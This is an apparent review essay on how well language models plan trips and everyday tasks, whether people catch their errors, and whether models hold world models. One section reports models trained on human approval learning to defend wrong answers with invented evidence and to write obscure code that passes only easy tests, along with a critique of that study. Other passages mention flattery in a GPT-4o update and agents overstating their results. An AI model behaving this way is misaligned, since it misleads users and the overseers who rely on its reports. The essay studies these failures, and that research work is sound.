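*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on planning trips of three, five or seven days. Each plan had to satisfy up to 13 constraints. Five were requests about things like the budget, room type or cuisine. The other eight were common sense, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice and staying at least a hotel's minimum number of nights. GPT-4 Turbo met all the constraints in 0.6% of its plans when it had to look up flights and hotels itself, and in 4.4% when it started with all the information it needed.

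With that information, GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 80.6% of the individual common-sense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all eight. As with long plans, the probabilities multiply. If the eight constraints were independent and each were met 80.6% of the time, all eight would hold in about 18% of plans. GPT-4 Turbo did especially badly on the two constraints that depend on the plan as a whole. It kept to the budget in 25% to 37% of plans, depending on difficulty, and met the minimum stay in 29% to 37%.

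Some of these failures come from breaking rules that the models never saw. For example, the request doesn't include a rule against repeating restaurants, and a traveller who liked one might be happy to go back. The scores therefore slightly understate how usable the plans are.

TravelPlanner scores have since risen a great deal, but mainly for systems that check plans as they build them. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (January 2025) reports that, with one attempt per task, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of the tasks and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 11.7%. Gemini solved 95.6% when a program scored its plans and it could keep combining and improving the best ones, which took an average of 174 calls to the model per task. *TriFlow* (2025), which uses GPT-4o in a process with several rounds of checking, reached 91.1%.

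More recent models don't necessarily do well without such help. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard agent designs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The agents solved between 7% and 15% of the tasks, though most satisfied around four-fifths of the individual constraints. When the same model had to state a condition that should hold after each action, such as the hotel fitting the remaining budget, and confirm it before moving on, the score rose to 61.7%. Part of the gain came from a filter that removed constraint-breaking options before the model chose. Runs that still failed had confirmed 44% of their conditions on average, and most of them failed on the hotel or the journey home.

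| System | Plans meeting every TravelPlanner constraint |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, looking up its own information (2024) | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the information supplied (2024) | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, one attempt, with the information supplied (2025) | 11.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, with repeated scoring and revision (2025) | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o in TriFlow (2025) | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, standard agents (2026) | 7–15% |
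| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confirming each condition (2026) | 61.7% |

The systems didn't all receive the same information, so small differences between rows mean little. But the effect of checking is too large for this to explain, since an older model with a scoring program did far better than a newer model without one.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is a harder test that better shows what a strong model can do. It gave 15 models 533 trip requests, each with at least one valid solution. It used fixed rules to check whether every flight and hotel existed, the traveller had time to get between places, and the trip was within budget and suited the traveller. GPT-5.6 met all the requirements in 46.2% of its plans. The next-best model, Kimi-K2.5, did so in 17.1%, and the median was 6.6%.

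GPT-5.6 was good at most of the separate requirements. Its plans contained no invented flights, hotels or attractions 94.9% of the time, and 86.3% had workable timings. It had most trouble with needs that the traveller didn't spell out, such as suitable facilities when the request mentioned a disability or children. It failed to meet such needs fully in 53.7% of the tasks where they applied. These are latent failures too, because a booking site will accept a reservation at a hotel without step-free access, and a guest who uses a wheelchair may find out only on arrival.

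Qi and colleagues decided in advance which facilities each type of traveller required, so their rules may reject some trips that real travellers would enjoy. They also tested no Claude or Gemini models, which include many of the strongest. But a separate test, *LiveGeo* (2026), found a similar gap in Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's best models. It correctly judged whether a trip was feasible 97.1% of the time, but passed most of the checks on the routes themselves only about 20% of the time.

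Omissions are common in travel plans, as they are in recipes. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests plans for several people travelling together, found that missing transport between places in the same city was by far the main structural error. An itinerary with a museum in the morning and a restaurant at noon looks complete even if it doesn't include the journey between them, and the omission becomes a problem only when the group leaves the museum.

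## Do people notice when a plan is wrong?

A group that reads its itinerary closely may notice the missing bus ride before leaving the museum, but how often people catch such errors varies widely. In one experiment with stacked blocks, most people who received a wrong plan noticed. In another, with everyday tasks such as booking a repair, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. Much seems to depend on whether people have anything to check the plan against.

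### The benefit of the doubt

A validator can reject a Blocksworld plan because everyone agrees on the rules, but nobody has written down the rules for a kitchen or a wedding. Valmeekam and colleagues noted in the first version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that such everyday domains have no accepted world model. They meant an agreed description of what each action requires and changes, not something inside a language model. Without one, they wrote, people often give the benefit of the doubt to plausible-sounding plans that nobody could carry out.

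Readers can miss errors in a plan because they fill in its gaps. If a plan says to microwave the milk, a reader assumes that somebody has taken it out of the fridge and poured it into a cup. This is usually harmless, since a person following the plan would fill in the same gaps. But when researchers use readers' verdicts to score a model, it gets credit for knowledge that the readers supplied.

The 2022 household experiment relied on verdicts of this kind. Readers approved far more of GPT-3's plans than the simulator could run, and the gap was mostly due to wording. After Huang and colleagues fixed the wording, about a quarter of the plans still didn't run. Readers probably approved some of those, but the study's scores don't show how many. Readers also rejected 30% of the plans that people had written, even though all of those ran, so they weren't simply lenient.

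An experiment on GPT-4's Blocksworld plans better shows how much leniency raises the success rate. In a later version of their paper, Valmeekam and colleagues checked the plans under looser rules. The check ignored preconditions, so the hand could lift a block from under another. It also let every fact stay true once an action had made it true. About 61% of the plans reached the goal under these rules, compared with roughly 35% under the real ones.

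The invalid four-step plan for the three-block tower would pass this check because it includes putting B on C and then A on B, and the check doesn't test whether the hand could get A out from under C. A person who skims a plan to see whether it covers everything does something similar. The other 39% of GPT-4's plans missed the goal even under the forgiving rules, so a reader who compared them with the goal would have had a fair chance of noticing.

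### People who had the rules in front of them

The same group ran two studies in which some people worked on a Blocksworld task alone and others received a suggested plan from a language model. In the first, by Valmeekam and colleagues, 17 of 23 people (74%) wrote a valid plan alone, and 18 of 22 (82%) did so with a suggestion. The difference is about two people and could easily be chance. The suggestions came from Instruct-GPT3, an early OpenAI model that solved only 7% of such tasks, so few people can have succeeded by copying them.

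The second study was larger and used GPT-4. The researchers compared 49 people working alone with 48 who received suggestions, and found no significant difference in accuracy, time taken or mental effort. Only three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those three submitted it as their plan. GPT-4 solved about a third of these tasks. If its suggestions were right at that rate, about 32 people received a wrong one, and roughly nine in ten of them noticed.

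This is the best evidence that people can catch a model's planning errors, but the conditions were better than most people have when they plan a holiday. The tasks had at most five blocks, and participants had just worked through an example. The researchers recommended pen and paper, warned that the AI could make mistakes, and asked each person whether the suggestion was correct. They also paid $1.50 more for a valid plan than for an invalid one. Even so, the suggestions saved no measurable time, perhaps because checking a plan took about as long as writing one.

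The researchers think the few people who were fooled may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

### Trust in everyday plans

People were much worse at judging plans for everyday tasks. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions as they happened, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws. Before each plan ran, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome.

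The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all judged the same six plans. The second column in the table below combines the results from their two groups. The third column shows the results from the group that could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions.

| Task | People who trusted the plan | Correct result when the assistant worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 84% | 0% |
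| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm (correct plan) | 96% | 95% |
| Book return flights (correct plan) | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the correct ones. Across all participants, He and colleagues found a correlation of 0.056 between trust and plan quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

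Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks. The currency plan put both exchanges into a single step, so the software carried out only one of them. A tutorial had explained that each step could hold only one action, but the plan would look fine to anyone who had forgotten this. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked. The Japan plan was correct, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

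A plan's quality was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work. People's trust didn't closely match the results either. More than four in five people trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and about as many trusted the plan for Japan, which rarely did.

People were right about whether a plan was correct 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. After watching the assistant work, they were right about whether the result was correct 64% of the time. Those who had used automated assistants more were slightly worse at judging the results.

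When people could correct the assistant's actions, the share of correct Japan trips rose from 6% to 23%, but about three-quarters were still wrong. Anyone could have found a mismatch by comparing the itinerary with the request, which required a visit to the Nara deer park on 4 October, among other things.

Editing the plans beforehand was less useful. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also changed the three correct plans and on average made them slightly worse. Others saw nothing to change, including one participant who wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

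The participants were online workers who earned an extra five pence for each correct result, and the money and bookings in the tasks weren't real. Someone paying their own credit card bill would probably check the plan more carefully. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. A current one would make fewer mistakes in tasks this simple, but people wouldn't necessarily find the remaining mistakes easier to see.

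### Plans for people's own lives

People have more reason to check a plan for something they want to do. For *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) interviewed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, while each used ChatGPT to plan for a personal goal, such as losing weight, learning to make films or touring Yellowstone.

Several participants caught errors. One traveller, who was due to arrive at night, noticed that ChatGPT had planned for a daytime arrival. Another found citations to works that didn't exist. A third said that facts needed checking one by one, and a fourth would have checked health advice against the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In 15 of the study's 89 prompts, participants asked for facts or challenged ChatGPT to justify an answer. In one of these, the participant asked whether it had reliable sources or had guessed.

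Many of the complaints were about how poorly a plan fitted the user's own life, which is the part users know best. The Yellowstone traveller knew when the flight landed, but a first-time visitor is much less likely to know how long the drive between two viewpoints takes. People may therefore be worst at checking the parts of a plan they most needed help with. One participant told Wang and Liu that users should have a basic understanding of a subject before they ask ChatGPT about it, but many people ask because they lack that understanding.

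The interviews probably made participants more careful than usual, since the interviewer asked which parts of the plan felt uncertain. Nobody tracked the plans over months to see how they turned out. The study can therefore show that people notice some errors, but not how many they miss.

### Experts and research ideas

Experts should find it easier to judge a plan in their own field. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this with research proposals in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took 19 ideas for prompting language models from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In an earlier study, experts had scored the ideas as written proposals, without knowing whether a person or the system had written them.

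The researchers then assigned each idea at random to one of 43 other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
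|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures. After people carried the ideas out, the AI ones scored lower on all four. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, so the larger fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be. The results show that experts overrated the AI ideas on paper, but not that human ideas are better.

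The early reviews suggest why. The expert reviewers had no experimental results, so they often gave the method the benefit of the doubt and assumed it would work. One wrote that a project would be worth publishing "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough".

After the experiments, reviewers criticized weak results and faults they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader might have predicted some of these faults from the proposals. In most cases, the proposals' scores were only weakly related to the scores given after the experiments. Among the AI ideas, those that had most excited reviewers as proposals even tended to excite them less after the experiments.

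Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers who carried out the ideas had made them worse. Six of the AI proposals called for human judges to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions. The researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, which might have lowered the scores a little. But reviewers rated the code quality equally and thought both sets of projects followed the original ideas about equally well.

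A research idea can fail even if its plan contains no mistake, because nobody knows in advance whether a new method will work. But that was equally true of the human ideas, and their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed. The experts seem to have been especially bad at recognizing weak AI proposals. Results help only if they are reported accurately, and in Epoch AI's study of AI research, the agents overstated their achievements when they wrote them up.

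### Can training on human approval hide errors?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of answers that merely look right, this process could teach a model to make its errors more convincing.

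*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this in two kinds of task. In one, a small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often both groups approved wrong answers.

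| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programs had become harder to read, and they passed the few simple tests the students wrote but failed the full set. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests.

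The study's set-up had serious problems, which cast doubt on its apparent finding that ordinary training makes models misleading. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passages at all. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so there was little left to reward except persuasive writing.

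Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model that could handle them. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human readers, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming task, where the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that short inputs and limited information are realistic because human evaluators also work without all the facts, but their paper hadn't mentioned either restriction.

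The original figures are therefore weak evidence about standard training. They may still be evidence about training in which the judge can't check the facts, and planning could easily be such a case. A person comparing two itineraries for a city they have never visited is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't read the passage. Nobody in this dispute tested plans, so this is only a possibility.

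The critics accept that training on approval can in principle mislead people, and say that it has done so in real products trained on user feedback. Flattery is a related problem, because a model that flatters its users is unlikely to tell them that their plan won't work. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become excessively flattering. One of the people Wang and Liu interviewed said that ChatGPT would be more believable if it gave fewer compliments.

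### Why unnoticed errors are undercounted

People notice some errors when they follow the plan. A traveller who drives to a hot spring that doesn't exist knows at once that the plan was wrong, and may complain publicly. Cases like this, or the disappointed guidebook buyers Kambhampati described, show that people act on wrong plans but not how often, because nobody knows how many plans people followed without trouble.

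They are also a biased sample, since they leave out the errors that nobody noticed. A family that pays too much for a roundabout route may never learn that a better one existed. In the case of the contaminated salad from the SIMMER study, a guest who falls ill two days later may blame a restaurant. For a complaint to reach the public, the error has to show, someone has to trace it to the plan, and that person has to report it:

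```
reported errors = wrong plans × P(error shows) × P(traced to the plan) × P(reported)
```

Each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. Suppose people follow 1,000 wrong plans. If 40% of the errors become visible, people trace half of those to the plan, and 5% of those people report it, the public hears of ten cases. These numbers are invented, but even fairly high probabilities would leave most errors unreported. A fall in complaints could also be misleading, because if models stop inventing places but still leave out waiting periods and closing times, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

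Experiments avoid this problem when the researchers know which plans are wrong. Because He and colleagues knew this, they could see that only 52% of their tasks ended with a correct result, even though more than 80% of the participants' written comments were positive.

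## Do language models contain a model of the world?

The last part of the view is that language models write bad plans because they have no internal model of the world. Researchers have looked for such a model inside networks, tested for it through behaviour, and proved a theorem about which agents must have one. Their answers differ partly because they mean different things by "world model".

### What people mean by a world model

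The term "world model" now covers video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict how an environment will change, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In arguments about language models, people usually mean one of three things by it.

In the most demanding sense, a world model is a full simulator that could predict the result of any action in any situation. In the least demanding sense, it is a partial map of one domain, such as a record of which block rests on which. An intermediate sense is an internal state that also predicts the effects of actions, for example that lifting a block clears the one beneath it.

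Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, defines a world model as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and can "predict the next state of the world that will result from this action" (Brown University, 2026). A planner with such a model can compare several actions before taking any of them. LeCun doubts that systems can learn to make such predictions from text alone, and wants to train them on video, sound and scientific data. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying of language models and everyday planning that "they're just never going to get there." The French data protection authority, CNIL, distinguishes LeCun's aim of envisaging future states from merely modelling the world as it is in *From language models to world models*.

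In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined a world model as a persistent representation of some part of the world that the system updates as things change. A chess program that represented the position correctly at move 5 but had lost track of a bishop by move 30 would lack a world model by this definition, even if it could recite the rules.

Marcus has long cited mistakes that no person would make as evidence that language models lack world models. *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If that is right, occasional absurd errors can't show that a system lacks a world model, since people would fail the same test.

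Other researchers argue that training a network to predict text can build a world model without anyone intending it. Predicting the next move in a game is hard without knowing the position, so a network that tracks the position will make fewer errors, and training reinforces whatever reduces errors. Alternatively, the network might learn only surface statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. Both kinds of network could produce the same text, so researchers started looking inside the networks.

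### Reading a board from inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. Trapped discs change colour, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, such as "F5, D6", without being given the board, rules or colours.

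One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. On games that did begin with that move, only 0.02% of the network's choices were illegal.

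They then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activity, while a nonlinear probe can combine it in more complicated ways. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Network | Illegal moves | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
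|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The 1.7% suggests that the network had worked out the board from the moves. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the board inside the network. They chose a square, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe read it as black:

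```
x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x
```

Here x is the network's activity, p(x) is the board the probe reads from it, and B′ is the altered board. L measures the mismatch between the two boards, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original board.

The network's predictions changed to match the moves that were legal on the altered board, as they should if it used its internal board. Compared with those legal moves, its predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another test, on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Surface statistics can't easily explain this, because no sequence of moves in the training data led to those boards.

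Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board after all, if it was trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral and Llama 2, recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

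Othello-GPT therefore has a partial map and uses it. It also computes some effects of actions, since it can't determine the discs' colours without working out which discs each move turned over. But these are effects of moves already on the list, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether the network predicts the results of moves it might make, as LeCun's definition requires. Othello-GPT was also trained only on Othello, whereas a general language model would have to learn about boards, kitchens and contracts from the same mass of text.

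### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can choose legal moves with little information about the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

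Vafa and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "N, NW, E". One network learned from shortest routes, another from near-shortest routes that allowed for differences in traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

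On ordinary rides, each of the three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes correctly identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The stricter test examines which directions a network allows after a given route. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any directions that work after one must work after the other. The compression score measures how well the network follows this rule. If two routes lead to different places, some directions must work after one but not the other, and the distinction score measures how many of these differences the network reproduces. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both.

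The researchers also added detours. With a fixed probability at each move, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
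| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first two networks failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour. Detours that rare would hardly hinder a driver with a map. The network trained on random walks did much better, completing 51% of routes at the highest detour rate even when the detour was always the turn it assigned the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues also used the routes from the random-walk network to draw the street map those routes implied. This map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. For comparison, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent and that its mistakes weren't just random slips.

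### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a very accurate map. The network's activity had a distinct pattern for each intersection. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection, the network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the replacement.

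Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned the streets. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which pattern grew most afterwards. For 77% of the streets, it was the pattern for the intersection that the move leads to. This is close to what LeCun asks for, a model that computes the next state from the current state and an action. The network also had what they call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

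The network failed because it stopped representing the taxi's location correctly. It represents thousands of intersections as patterns in a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. Normally the correct pattern is strong enough to stand out, but it weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of this test. The pattern for a different intersection can then become stronger than the correct one, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. These mistakes aren't random, which may be why adding random mistakes produced a much better map.

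When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, so errors in that representation were only part of the problem. The network also represented the position correctly in all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed. A low compression score therefore doesn't prove that a network represents positions incorrectly.

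This overturns the original conclusion about the random-walk network, but not about the other two. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on near-shortest routes. Both networks had a working goal compass, so they apparently navigated by heading in the right direction without a detailed map. The earlier probes probably did better because they averaged over rides, which pass through some intersections far more often than others.

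Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games had a coherent model of the board and coped well with detours, but the one trained on championship games did badly on both counts. Random games show what happens after poor moves as well as good ones. Most writing about how to do things describes sensible actions, so a language model may learn less about what follows from foolish ones. *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), an essay by a sceptic, describes a chess game in which the author exploited this weakness by deliberately playing weak moves, which the model would rarely have seen, instead of standard openings.

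The way a network learns also affects its model of the world. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared one with an ordinary network of the same size. They could read the correct next intersection after a move 95% of the time in the new network and 82% in the ordinary one. The two networks handled detours about equally well, succeeding 78.5% and 77.5% of the time, so a better map did little for navigation in this case.

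### Choosing a word in advance

A language model acts by writing, so another test of foresight is whether it prepares for words it hasn't written yet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity associated with "rabbit" had appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted the activity for a word of their choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of a word chosen in advance in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

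Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models. To count as planning, a model had to have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word later and also to write earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to predict the model's later words from its internal activity wasn't enough, because that could be possible even for a model that was counting 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning.

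Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the activity representing "accountant", models that had been right did worse, and when they boosted it, models that had been wrong did much better.

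Some models could work out a later word but failed to choose earlier words that fit it. Given a prompt in which four of five dogs went away, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one remained, but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The models mostly didn't make longer plans. On 985 couplets, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the activity that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had. Representing a rhyme in advance didn't help the models write towards it, except in a few short phrases such as "in the night".

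Hanna and Ameisen suggest that initial training does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", the mistake doesn't affect its next prediction, because the model continues from the correct word in the text. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so it might learn to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this, and even their largest model is small by current standards.

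These experiments are evidence that language models sometimes prepare for words beyond the next one. They are weaker evidence for a world model, because preparing for the word "rabbit" requires a representation of upcoming text, which is different from predicting what a real rabbit would do if someone opened its cage.

### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, no system can plan well without a world model. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, anyone who can give it goals and watch what it does can extract an accurate model of its environment from its choices.

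Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. A researcher can find out what success rate the robot's behaviour implies by having it pull one of two levers before it presses the button 100 times. The robot succeeds if it pulls the left lever and the door opens at most 50 times, or if it pulls the right lever and the door opens more than 50 times. A capable robot will pull the right lever. If the researcher then raises the threshold, the robot will switch to the left lever at around 70. The researcher can infer the probability from this switching point without the robot ever stating it.

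The theorem limits how far such an estimate can be from the truth:

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices, and n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. A failure rate of δ = 0.1 means the agent is at least 90% as likely as the best possible agent to reach each goal. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 22 percentage points of P for goals with 11 sub-goals, and within 7 points for goals with 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

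Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the immediate result of its first action without revealing anything about these probabilities. It only has to pick the best action, which doesn't require knowing how likely that action is to work.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and shows that agents need to be good at fewer goals than the original theorem required.

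LeCun might well welcome this result, because it supports his claim that general planning requires a world model. It doesn't show that any particular language model has one, since someone would first have to show that the model is capable enough. This condition is very strict in a world without chance, such as Blocksworld. An agent that always makes the same choices there either reaches a goal or doesn't, so to be "at least 90% as likely" to succeed as the best agent, it must never fail on the goals used in the proof. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 11 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues.

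Richens and colleagues offer some evidence that the condition could be looser. In a small simulated world with 20 states, they recovered a fairly accurate model from their agents' choices even when the agents failed completely at some goals. Language models might pass a looser test of this kind in narrow domains. The theorem is harder to apply to everyday environments, because shops close, prices change and people act unpredictably.

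Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans with it. The information is in the agent's choices, but a researcher might need to ask many questions to extract it. And if a language model gets its competence from a rulebook in the prompt, its choices could reflect those rules even if it didn't learn them in training.

### From small worlds to everyday models

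There is strong evidence that networks trained on a single small world contain partial maps of it. Researchers have read these maps, and editing them changed the networks' behaviour as expected. The best evidence that a network can predict the effects of actions comes from the Manhattan network, which, given a position and a move, produces the right next position for most streets. None of these studies suggests that the networks contain a full simulator.

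There is much less evidence about the language models that people use for planning. Vafa and colleagues tested several on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21. A missing world model could explain the low score, but the Manhattan network also scored badly on compression when it had the position right. Nobody looked inside GPT-4 to find out whether it has a world model.

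Other evidence on large models is mixed. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a series of Blocksworld actions only about a third of the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues later found that QwQ's internal representations of disguised actions came to reflect what the actions do, and that this helped it solve tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro has written valid plans for tasks with hundreds of blocks, which would be very hard without tracking the state somehow.

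A reasoning model's written notes about the state also give it a persistent record that it can update, much like the one Marcus asks for. Part of that record is outside the network, just as a person who plans with pencil and paper keeps part of the record outside their head. Whether to call the written part "internal" is mostly a matter of definition.

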